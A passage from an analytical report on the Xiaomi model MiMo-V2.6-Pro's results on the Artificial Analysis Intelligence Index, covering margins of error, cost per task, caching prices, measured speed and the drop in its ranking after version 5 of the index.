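Averaging over 66 tasks divides the variance by 66, which gives 0.00344. The square root is 0.059, so the standard error is 5.9 percentage points. The test has a 10% weight in the index, so this equals 0.59 index points. This test alone therefore gives a 95% interval of about ±1.2 index points.

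Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks three times, which reduces the standard error. If all 198 results were independent, the standard error would fall to 3.4 percentage points, or 0.34 index points. But a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so the true standard error is between that figure and the one for 66 results.

#### The whole index

The same calculation works for seven of the ten tests. The table uses GLM-5.3's results and treats repeated attempts at a task as a single attempt, which gives the largest plausible error.

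| Test | Number of tasks or questions | Standard error in index points |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 0.61 |
| CritPt | 70 | 0.47 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 0.31 |
| AA-LCR | 100 | 0.20 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,158 | 0.11 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 0.09 |
| AA-Omniscience | 6,000 | 0.07 |
| All seven combined | | 0.87 |

The combined figure is the square root of the sum of the squares. Three small tests produce about 90% of the variance, although they make up only 30% of the index. Adding questions to AA-Omniscience would barely change the index's precision, but doubling the tasks in Terminal-Bench would improve it noticeably.

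A standard error of 0.87 means a 95% interval of about 1.7 points either way. AA-Briefcase, GDPval-AA and SciCode would widen it somewhat.

Treating all repeated attempts as independent gives a combined standard error of 0.50 and an interval of about one point either way, which matches Hill-Smith's figure. That interval shows roughly how far a score might move if the firm ran the same tasks again. The wider interval also allows for the choice of tasks, so it better indicates how a model would do on other work of the same kind.

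#### Comparing two models

The gap between two models has its own error:

variance of the gap = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance measures how much the two models' errors vary together. If the firm reran the same tasks, the errors would be independent and the covariance would be zero. If two scores are each accurate to one point, the gap between them would then be accurate to about 1.4 points.

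On new tasks of a similar kind, if two scores each had a margin of error of 1.7 points and their errors were independent, the gap between them would have a margin of about 2.4 points. However, all models take the same tests and tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so their errors are positively correlated and the margin is smaller. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 1.7 points.

Two models less than 1.4 points apart are nearly tied. A gap of more than 2.4 points is fairly strong evidence that the higher-scoring model is better. If the gap is between 1.4 and 2.4 points, the higher-scoring model is probably better, but the evidence is weaker.

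None of this includes biased AI judges or faulty problems like those in CritPt, which more runs don't correct.

### Which gaps are safe

Most published scores are rounded to whole numbers, so a score of 45 can be anything from 44.5 to 45.5. The table compares each rival's possible range with Xiaomi's more exact 46.32.

| Rival | MiMo-V2.6-Pro's position, in points | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.2 to 7.2 behind | Safe |
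| GPT-6 Astra | about 6.5 behind | Safe |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 4.4 behind | Safe |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.2 to 4.2 behind | Safe |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1.2 to 2.2 behind | Probably behind |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2 to 1.2 behind | Near-tie |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.2 behind to 0.8 ahead | Near-tie |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.8 to 1.8 ahead | Near-tie |
| Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 | 1.8 to 2.8 ahead | Probably ahead |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.8 to 4.8 ahead | Safe |
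| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.8 to 5.8 ahead | Safe |
| Qwen3.8 Max, downloadable version | 5.8 to 6.8 ahead | Safe |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Pro | at least 6.8 ahead | Safe |

MiMo-V2.6-Pro ranks first among open-weight models, but only narrowly ahead of GLM-5.3. If the gap was 1.3 points, the middle of its range, there is roughly an 85% to 95% chance that MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the better model on this kind of test. 凤凰网 therefore overstated the lead when it wrote that the model had left all other open-weight models behind.

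## What the score cost: price, tokens and speed

MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost $0.13 per task on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, about a twenty-fifth of what GPT-6 Astra cost on version 4.3. Xiaomi charges little per token and gives a 99% discount on input its servers have recently processed. That discount matters a lot for agentic work.

### How Artificial Analysis computes cost per task

Artificial Analysis counts the tokens a model uses on each test, multiplies them by the price per token and divides the total by the number of tasks. It uses either the developer's own price or the median price across providers. It then averages the tests, using the same weights as for the score:

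cost per task = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

Here c is the average cost of one task on a test, and w is the test's weight. Long agentic tasks dominate the result. For example, if a project on AA-Briefcase costs $0.50 and a factual question on AA-Omniscience costs $0.001, the project adds 7.5 cents to the average and the question adds 0.015 cents, since both tests have a weight of 15%. A customer who only asks short questions will therefore pay far less than $0.13 for each, and one with long programming jobs may pay much more.

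Costs, like scores, can't be compared across versions of the index. When Artificial Analysis introduced the metric in June, it described a simpler calculation, the total cost divided by the total number of tasks. AA-Omniscience's 6,000 questions would make up more than half of those tasks and lower the average. The tests have also changed since then. In December, Artificial Analysis listed MiMo-V2.6-Pro's cost as $0.26 per task on version 5.0.2 (*Xiaomi*), twice the September figure, although Xiaomi's token prices in November were the same as at launch.

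### How the rivals compared

| Model | Score (v4.3) | Cost per task | Cost relative to MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 26 | $0.05 | 0.4 times |
| **MiMo-V2.6-Pro** | **46** | **$0.13** | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 38 | $0.18 | 1.4 times |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | $0.25 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (max) | 42 | $1.40 | 11 times |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 53 | $3.26 | 25 times |
| Grok 4.7 | 46 | $3.74 | 29 times |
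| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 53 | $7.63 | 59 times |

The rivals' costs come from Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3, except for Grok 4.7's, because that model came out two weeks later. Grok 4.7 scored the same as MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 29 times the cost. VentureBeat described it as affordably priced but heavy in its token use, and a low token price doesn't guarantee a low cost per task.

Xiaomi advertised its V2.6 models as costing a twentieth to a sixtieth as much as foreign models of equal intelligence, according to IT之家's *小米 MiMo-V2.6-Pro 正式上线 WorkBuddy，支持 1M 超长上下文多智能体分工协作等* (2026). The comparison with Grok 4.7 supports this. However, GPT-5.6 Luna, also foreign, cost only 1.4 times as much as MiMo-V2.6-Pro, though it scored eight points lower. Actu Alt Plus' *23 fois moins cher que Claude Opus 5* (2026) puts Xiaomi's price at one twenty-third of Opus 5's, but it compares token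 prices and leaves out how many tokens each model needs.

### What the Pareto frontier means

Artificial Analysis plots each model's score against its cost per task and draws a line through the models on the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model is both cheaper and higher-scoring. On 7 September, the frontier included MiMo-V2.5-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash, two settings of Claude Fable 5.1 and all five settings of GPT-6 Astra.

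MiMo-V2.6-Pro almost certainly joined the frontier on its release. GLM-5.3-Flash was on the frontier with a score of 42 at $0.25, so every model with a higher score must have cost at least that much, and none could match MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 46 points at $0.13. Only a cheap and strong model released in the following two weeks could have kept Xiaomi's model off the frontier, and Grok 4.7 was far too expensive. MiMo-V2.6-Pro also pushed GLM-5.3-Flash off the frontier, because it cost less and scored higher.

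The announcement gives no cost figures for the two closest open-weight rivals, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but the same reasoning gives a minimum. Both scored higher than GLM-5.3-Flash, so if either had cost less than $0.25 per task, the Flash model would not have been on the frontier. Both therefore cost at least $0.25 per task, about twice as much as MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

A place on the frontier doesn't make a model good value. Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort was on it despite costing more than twice as much as GPT-6 Astra, which also scored 53. Fable was probably ahead by a fraction of a point that rounding hides. At the other end, MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored only 26 but was on the frontier because it was very cheap.

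The chart can also make large price differences look small. In *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, Willison describes a version with a logarithmic cost axis from $0.02 to $3, on which equal distances represent equal ratios.

### Where the low cost comes from

Xiaomi's *API Pricing* (2026) lists these prices per million tokens outside China:

| Service | Input already in the cache | Other input | Output |
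|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $0.0036 | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| Batch | $0.0018 | $0.2175 | $0.435 |
| UltraSpeed | $0.036 | $4.35 | $8.70 |

The cache matters because each time an agent uses a tool, its software sends the model the whole record of the task so far, plus the tool's latest result. The provider can keep the results of processing the earlier text and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text, so the model doesn't have to process it again on every call.

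Take an agent that makes 50 calls, with a context that grows by 2,000 tokens each time. The first call has 2,000 input tokens and the last has 100,000. The total is:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 1,275 = 2.55 million tokens

Only 100,000 of these tokens are new. The other 2.45 million are repeats.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a cache: all input | 2,550,000 | $0.435 | $1.11 |
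| With a cache: new input | 100,000 | $0.435 | $0.044 |
| With a cache: repeated input | 2,450,000 | $0.0036 | $0.009 |

With caching, the input costs about $0.05 instead of $1.11. If half of the new tokens in each step were the model's own output, that output would add about $0.04.

This calculation assumes a cache hit rate of 100%, meaning that the provider finds all the repeated text in its cache. At 90%, the input would cost about $0.16, three times as much. Artificial Analysis bases its cost figures on each provider's typical hit rate, which it measures continuously, because the rate during a single run of the index could be unusually high or low.

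Xiaomi's cache discount used to be much smaller. On 22 May, Xiaomi's prices for MiMo-V2.5-Pro were $1.00 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $3.00 for output, and twice as much for contexts above 256,000 tokens. The agent's input would have cost $0.59 at those prices, even with perfect caching. Xiaomi later cut the output price by 71% and the cached input price by 98%, and it kept the new prices for V2.6.

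The network's design probably helps Xiaomi offer cached input so cheaply. In MiMo-V2.5-Pro, six out of every seven layers attend to only the last 128 tokens, according to vLLM. The provider needs to store the full context for only the remaining layers, so the cache for a long context is roughly a seventh of the usual size. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has the same number of parameters and likely a similar design.

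Xiaomi charges nothing extra for cache writes, which store new text in the cache, but it describes this as a limited-time offer.

### How many tokens the model used

MiMo-V2.6-Pro produced 140 million output tokens, including reasoning, across the whole index. Artificial Analysis calls this "somewhat verbose", but it equals the median for large open-weight models after rounding. The low cost therefore doesn't come from short answers. At Xiaomi's prices, these output tokens cost about $122.

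Kimi K3 would cost much more for the same number of tokens. ModelIndex's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), which compares 26 providers, lists a lowest price of $9.00 per million output tokens in early October. At that price, 140 million tokens would cost $1,260. The actual difference depends on how many tokens Kimi K3 uses.

MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 20 points higher than its predecessor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, but cost about 8 cents more per task. Artificial Analysis lists the older model at $0.05 per task on version 4.3.2. Token prices were the same for both, so the new model must have used more tokens or benefited less from the cache. One likely reason is that it keeps working on long tasks where the older model stopped or failed early.

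### Why the reported speeds differ

On the evening of the release, Franzen cited Artificial Analysis in reporting the model's speed as roughly 134 tokens per second. By 22 September, Artificial Analysis' page showed 51, below the average of 67 for comparable models. An agent writing 100,000 tokens would take about 12 minutes at the earlier speed and 33 minutes at the later one.

The most likely explanation is that the first figure was based on very few measurements. At the time, Artificial Analysis tested speed every three hours and published the median of the past 72 hours. Xiaomi released the model early on 22 September, Beijing time, and Franzen's article appeared less than ten hours later. Unless the firm had tested the model before its release, it had three or four measurements at most. If the first three tests showed 134 tokens per second and the next four showed 51, the median would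 drop to 51 within half a day.

Xiaomi's servers may have been fast at first because few people were using them. The lower figure, 51 tokens per second, looks more typical, since MiMo-V2.5-Pro ran at 48. It also fits better with Xiaomi's claim that UltraSpeed is up to 20 times as fast as the normal service. Twenty times 51 is about 1,000 tokens per second, the speed that Gizchina (2026) reported in June for the UltraSpeed version of MiMo-V2.5-Pro. That version ran on a standard server with eight chips and stored its experts' parameters at four bits each. UltraSpeed cost three times the standard rate for V2.5-Pro and ten times for V2.6.

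Artificial Analysis changed its method on 3 November, so later speeds aren't comparable with either figure. It now averages speeds over five days across several kinds of work, including agentic sessions, and counts the wait before the first token. In December, it reported that MiMo-V2.6-Pro took 36.1 minutes per task on version 5.0.2, excluding tool run time. The smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash cost half as much per task but took 61.6 minutes.

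Speed depends on the provider as well as the model. ModelIndex's *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) measured Flash at 29 tokens per second on Xiaomi's own service and 164 on Cohere's, both at the same token prices. Featherless, a third provider, reached 563 and charged less.

### What the API price leaves out

#### Whether Xiaomi sells below cost

Xiaomi doesn't publish what it costs to run the model, so outsiders can only look at what other companies charge. These are prices per million tokens for the two Pro models:

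| Provider | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | V2.5-Pro and V2.6-Pro | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| Doubleword | V2.5-Pro | $0.44 | $0.87 |
| DeepInfra | V2.5-Pro | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Novita | V2.5-Pro | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| PrimaLabs | V2.6-Pro | $4.00 | $8.00 |

Doubleword charges almost the same prices as Xiaomi, except for a somewhat higher price for cached input. It has less reason than Xiaomi to subsidise the model, although it may also be accepting losses to win customers. ModelIndex's *PrimaLabs API Pricing* (2026) shows that at least one provider sold input for V2.6-Pro at $0.348 in November, a fifth less than Xiaomi. These prices suggest that Xiaomi's price is at least close to what an efficient provider can afford.

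The higher prices are weaker evidence than they look. The comparison site LLM Stats lists DeepInfra at Xiaomi's old short-context price and Novita at Xiaomi's old long-context price, so both companies may have kept the prices from before Xiaomi's cut. PrimaLabs charges nearly as much as Xiaomi does for UltraSpeed, so it may be selling a faster service.

Even if the price covers the running costs, it may not recover the cost of training.

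#### What it takes to run the model

A company that runs the model itself needs eight H200 chips, which have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's parameters fill 1,020 gigabytes, according to Spheron, which rents out chips, so only about a tenth of the memory is left for users' contexts and everything else. At four bits per parameter, V2.6-Pro's parameters would fill about half as much.

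Such a server pays off only if it is busy. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, all eight cost $24 an hour, which would buy about 28 million output tokens from Xiaomi. To produce that many in an hour, the server would have to generate about 7,700 tokens per second, enough for 150 users at 51 tokens per second each. The break-even point is somewhat lower because Xiaomi also charges for input. A company with a few dozen users would probably spend less by using the API, but it may still want its own server if it needs to keep its data in-house.

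Other providers may also run the model differently. ModelIndex lists one that serves Flash with four-bit parameters and a context window of 66,000 tokens instead of a million. Its customers might not get the quality that Artificial Analysis measured. Artificial Analysis runs a separate Endpoint Accuracy Index to detect such differences for selected open-weight models.

#### What failures cost

Cost per task includes the tasks that a model gets wrong. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, MiMo-V2.6-Pro failed 65.1% of the tasks in Xiaomi's results, and GPT-6 Astra failed 40.9% in Artificial Analysis' results. Suppose each attempt costs the index average, and each failure costs an employee F dollars' worth of time. The expected costs are:

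MiMo-V2.6-Pro: 0.13 + 0.651 × F

GPT-6 Astra: 3.26 + 0.409 × F

The two models cost the same overall when F, the cost of a failure, is about $13. If a failure costs more than that, Astra is cheaper for this kind of work, even though it costs 25 times as much per task.

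## October to December 2026: other tests and version 5 of the index

MiMo-V2.6-Pro led the open-weight models on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index for five weeks at most. In mid-October it also ranked first among them on three other tests. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 with version 5. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored below 31 on the new version, behind Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, two older models it had beaten in September.

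### Four results in October

On 15 October, Xiaomi publicised four recent results from Artificial Analysis and Arena, a website that ranks models by how they perform for real users. The Chinese news site 快科技 (2026), in *小米MiMo-V2.6-Pro上线仅三周*, reported them as follows:

| Test | What it measures | Result | Place among open-weight models | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Code changes good enough to merge | 45% | 1st | $0.18 |
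| Cyber Index | Finding and fixing security flaws | 56 | 1st | – |
| Agent Arena | How agent sessions go for real users | – | 1st | about $0.11 |
| AA-3D | Interactive 3D scenes | – | 2nd | – |

Xiaomi added that the model was on the Pareto frontier for performance and cost in the three tests it led. The company did not give the model's overall rankings, which would have shown how far it was behind the best proprietary models.

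#### FrontierCode 1.1

FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which makes coding agents. The model has to change the code of a real open-source project well enough for the project's maintainers to accept the change. Code that passes its tests can still fall short of that, for example by altering more than necessary, ignoring the project's style or risking new faults elsewhere.

The result fits how Xiaomi trained the model. In the RL run, 68% of the tasks were in programming, and AI graders scored the quality of working code. FrontierCode's tasks are private, so MiMo-V2.6-Pro is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

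#### The Cyber Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Cyber Index on 25 September, four days after MiMo-V2.6-Pro came out. It covers defensive security work and combines three tests:

| Test | Contributor | Task |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-Bench-AA | Collinear AI | Find a flaw in a described part of a program and repair it without breaking anything (120 tasks) |
| DeepsecBench-AA | Vercel | Find the flaws that experts have confirmed in open-source applications |
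| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Berkeley RDI | Find, reproduce and repair memory errors in C and C++ programs (131 tasks) |

The first two are private. The models work from the source code, and none of the tests asks for a working attack.

Xiaomi's training again resembled part of the test. Its cybersecurity tasks required the model to crash a program through one particular flaw, much like the reproduction step in CyberGym-E2E-AA, but they made up only 4% of the RL run.

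Artificial Analysis marks safety blocks, where a model's safety system stops it from doing the work, separately in its charts. A proprietary model with strict filters could therefore score below a less skilled open-weight model.

#### Agent Arena

Agent Arena uses records of users' real work with agents instead of set tasks. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, explains that Arena checks whether users confirm that a task is done, praise the agent, complain or correct it. Arena also counts errors in the commands the agent runs. It then uses a method based on randomisation to estimate how much better or worse sessions go with each model than with the average one.

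A model at 0% is average, and one at +5% does better than average. The average depends on which models take part, so a model's figure can fall when stronger ones join.

MiMo-V2.6-Pro's lead in October may have been very small. Kimi K3's figure was +0.9% in early November, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro's was +1.05% two weeks later. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different weeks, but the difference is much smaller than the margins of error, which for the top model in November was three percentage points either way.

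#### AA-3D

AA-3D tests whether a model can write interactive 3D experiences. Artificial Analysis ranks the models by Elo rating. The ratings published in early November included 1033 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 966 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 583 for an older open-weight model called Inkling.

Visual design made up 13% of Xiaomi's RL tasks, so second place here is also in line with the training.

### The comparison with Claude Opus 5

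凤凰网 claimed that MiMo-V2.6-Pro matched Claude Opus 5 on most agentic benchmarks. The French site Developpez.com went further in its launch coverage, *Xiaomi lance les modèles d'agents IA omnimodaux MiMo-V2.6*, writing that the model surpassed Opus 5 on key benchmarks.

The October results can't confirm either claim, because Xiaomi gave only rankings among open-weight models. In September, Opus 5 was clearly ahead on both the index and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

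The best support for the claim of parity comes from Design Arena, where people vote on designs. 凤凰网 reports that Xiaomi's model ranked above Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the website category. The claim therefore seems fair for the look of a web page, but too strong for agentic work in general.

### What changed in version 5

Version 5 was the largest revision since January. Artificial Analysis removed three tests, added two and replaced three others with new editions, leaving nine tests in four equal categories. The table shows the weights in percent.

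| Category | Test | v4.3 | v5 | Private in v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | 10 | 5 | No |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 | – | 15 | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science | – | 15 | No |
| | CritPt | 10 | 10 (v2, hard subset) | Yes |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience | 15 | 15 (v1.1) | Yes |
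| | Humanity's Last Exam | 10 | 10 (HLE-Diamond) | No |
| Removed | GDPval-AA | 10 | – | |
| | SciCode | 10 | – | |
| | AA-LCR | 5 | – | |

Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, up from 45%.

FrontierCode 2.0 came out on the same day as version 5. It has 132 tasks, and the model attempts each one three times. A change that fails any blocking check scores zero. 杨 (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that the projects' maintainers grade the changes. But according to the Artificial Analysis methodology, the grading is automatic and combines software tests with a checklist that an AI judge applies.

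Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks from five fields. The model works in a command-line terminal and must pass every check for a task to count.

The three new editions fix known problems:

- CritPt's authors revised their physics problems, whose errors had put the earlier edition under review. The new edition has 70 problems, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. Models can now run Python code while they work.
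- HLE-Diamond is a cleaned selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.
- AA-Omniscience shrank from 6,000 questions to 3,000, because the firm removed public questions and ones that had become too easy. Models scored about two points lower on the test's own scale.

#### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index alongside version 5 to compare models over several years. It covers the main language models released since November 2022. 杨 reports that its design draws on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch's method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. It can therefore compare two models that took different tests by using other models that took both tests.

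The Intelligence Index remains the firm's main measure of how current models compare.

### Which models passed MiMo-V2.6-Pro

*Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), published by Artificial Analysis on 5 November, reports that Inkling 2 Small, from the US company Thinking Machines, scored 31 on version 5.0.1 of the index. It tied with Gemini 3.8 Flash and ranked above MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which therefore scored below 31.

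Many proprietary models, including several released after September, also scored higher than Xiaomi's on version 5. The table leaves most of them out. It shows four models with released or promised weights that were ahead, along with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which MiMo-V2.6-Pro had beaten in September:

| Model | Appeared | Score (v4.3) | Score (v5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 October | about 50 or more | 46 |
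| GLM-5.3 | August | 45 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | October | 39 (September edition) | 32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 41 | 31 (v5.0.1) |
| Inkling 2 Small | by 5 November | – | 31 (v5.0.1) |
| **MiMo-V2.6-Pro** | 21 September | **46** | **below 31 (v5.0.1)** |

Of the five models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Inkling 2 Small came out after September, and DeepSeek updated V4.1 Flash in October (the 1017 in its name appears to be a date). These three might have passed MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the old tests too.

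GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are real reversals, because both were already on sale when MiMo-V2.6-Pro took the lead.

#### How much the reversals mean

The swap between GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro is the less surprising of the two changes. GLM-5.3 was only about a point behind in September, so a small change to the tests could have put it ahead.

Version 5 is also less precise than version 4.3 for models in this range, because it gives half its weight to four tests with few tasks. The September method for estimating the error can be applied to those four. The calculation takes 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 42% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 45% on CritPt as typical results and again counts repeated attempts as one:

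| Test | Tasks | Weight | Standard error in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 15% | 0.59 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 15% | 0.60 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 10% | 0.61 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 10% | 0.79 |
| All four combined | | | 1.3 |

The comparable figure for version 4.3 was 0.87. If MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 30, it was still nearly tied with GLM-5.3.

The change relative to Gemini 3.8 Flash is harder to attribute to chance. MiMo-V2.6-Pro was about five points ahead in September and behind in November. However, Gemini's later result is for high effort, while Franzen's report from September doesn't state the setting.

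Gemini's results suggest that it gained from the new emphasis on science. It was rated only 1203 on AA-Briefcase, compared with 1527 for Inkling 2 Small, and lost 2.4 index points as a result. The two models still tied overall. Gemini did better in research-level physics, scoring 65% on CritPt v2 against Inkling's 56%, and in factual knowledge.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the gap of 12 points

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised to publish the weights. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* dates their release to 4 November. 问舟 and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported it on 5 November. The difference may be due to time zones.

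The model therefore passed MiMo-V2.6-Pro on or soon after 24 October, but it became open-weight only in November. By then GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's update had already taken the lead among open-weight models on version 5.

#### Where the figure of 3 points comes from

Artificial Analysis announced that the gap between open-weight and proprietary models had widened from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5. Both figures refer to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available. In September, MiMo-V2.6-Pro had been 7 points behind the best proprietary models.

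Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-point gap to the leader also gives a rough idea of its score on version 4.3. The best score on that version was already 53 in September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro must have scored about 50 or more, at least four points above MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on version 5 of the index, at least 15 points more than Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's earlier score of 46 was on version 4.3, so the matching scores do not mean the two models performed equally well.

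The gap was much larger for models that people could download on 27 October. The best of them scored 32, 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and below Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model that scored 36.

#### How Moonshot improved the model

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size as Kimi K3. According to 问舟, Moonshot gave Kimi K3 another round of large-scale RL covering hundreds of fields. Moonshot also changed some of the layers that attend to the whole context. Raschka counts 24 such layers, which now attend to up to 2,048 selected earlier tokens instead of all of them. As a result, processing long contexts takes less compute.

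Moonshot and Xiaomi both made their biggest gains of the autumn through more training, without enlarging their networks. But Moonshot's model is nearly three times as large as Xiaomi's, and its training covered more kinds of work.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 67% of the tasks, more than any other model that Artificial Analysis had measured. MiMo-V2.6-Pro solved 34.9% in Xiaomi's own test. Moonshot reported 65.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, in figures that 问舟 reproduces, so the order of the top two depends on who runs the test.

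Moonshot AI's new model, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, is harder to use freely than Xiaomi's. Its download page lists Moonshot's own license instead of a standard one. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes.

### Why the score fell

MiMo-V2.6-Pro's parameters did not change between September and November, so the fall of 15 points or more came from changes to the index. The results support some possible explanations better than others.

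#### Harder tests

GPT-6 Astra's score at max effort rose from 53 on version 4.3 to 57 on version 5, while GLM-5.3's score at max effort fell from 45 to 32, so the tests did not become harder for every model.

Scores were higher on some of the new editions than on the old ones. GLM-5.3 solved 19% of the old CritPt problems, and the best open-weight model in September probably did not score much higher. On the new hard subset, with Python available, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 45% and GPT-6 Astra solved 72%.

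#### Different tests and weights

This explanation has the most support. GLM-5.3's results show how it works, because they are known for each test on version 4.3.

In version 5, Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR and halved the weight of GDP.pdf. That removed 30% of the old index. In September, this part had given GLM-5.3:

5.9 + 5.9 + 4.0 + 0.55 = 16.4 points

FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science took over the same 30%. The best results for any model with released weights were 28% and 13%, both by DeepSeek's update. GLM-5.3 can't have gained more than:

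0.15 × 28 + 0.15 × 13 = 4.2 + 1.95 = 6.2 points

The exchange therefore cost GLM-5.3 at least 10 of the 13 points it lost.

MiMo-V2.6-Pro had almost the same GDPval-AA rating as GLM-5.3 and lost the same 5.9 points there. If it was also about as good as GLM-5.3 on SciCode and AA-LCR, it too lost around 10 points in the exchange. It probably lost slightly more than GLM-5.3 on GDP.pdf, where its ability to read page images probably helped it.

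GPT-6 Astra lost far less from the same exchange of tests. It scored 42% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 63% on Terminal-Bench-Science, earning 15.8 index points from the two new tests. Terminal-Bench-Science alone put it at least 7.5 index points ahead of every model with released weights, more than its lead over MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September.

The announcement of version 5 includes no results for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but Xiaomi's own tests and the best open-weight results limit what it can have scored:

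| Test | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Index points in v5 |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 53.1% (Xiaomi's test) | 2.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 34.9% (Xiaomi's test) | 3.5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 28% at most | 4.2 at most |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 13% at most | 2.0 at most |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 45% at most | 4.5 at most |

The last three limits depend on Artificial Analysis having tested the model by 27 October, which isn't certain. Raschka copies the firm's scores into his gallery. On 2 November he found 87 of the models in his gallery on the firm's website, but only 15 had a total for version 5.0.

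If the limits hold, these five tests gave MiMo-V2.6-Pro at most 17 points, although they make up 55% of the index.

The comparison with Inkling 2 Small also suggests that MiMo-V2.6-Pro lost ground on the other tests. Inkling solved only 13% of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks and scored 46% on AutomationBench-AA, both of which were already in version 4.3. MiMo-V2.6-Pro should have been about 2.5 points ahead on these two tests. It finished behind Inkling overall, so it must have lost more than 2.5 points to it on the remaining seven.

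Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model of about the same size from the French company Mistral, is similarly weak in coding and science. It scored 26 on version 5.0. Raschka calculates that it scored 41 for knowledge work and 32 for general ability, but only 19 for coding and 13 for science.

#### Training that fitted public tests

杨 offers another explanation. He says open-weight models had gained points by being trained for public question sets, and lost those points when version 5 made more of the questions private.

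This predicts that open-weight models should do worst on the private tests. They did not. The two tests that Artificial Analysis names as having the widest gaps, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, are both public:

| Test | Private | Best result | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | No | 68% | 37% | 31 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 63% | 34% | 29 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 72% | 45% | 27 |
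| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 46% | 25.5% | 20.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | No | 67% | 67% | 0 |

Terminal-Bench-Science is weak evidence, because it was new to the index and developers had little reason to train for it. HLE-Diamond is better evidence, because its questions come from a test that had been public for well over a year.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's results give 杨 some support. The model led on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test that had been in the index since 7 September, but solved only half as many tasks on Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses the same kind of terminal. Moonshot could have trained the model for the first test, or the model could just be better at programming than at science.

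The case that MiMo-V2.6-Pro was trained for public tests is weaker still. It did poorly on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where such training should have helped. In October it led the open-weight models on FrontierCode 1.1 and the Cyber Index, which use mostly private tasks.

#### Reasoning effort

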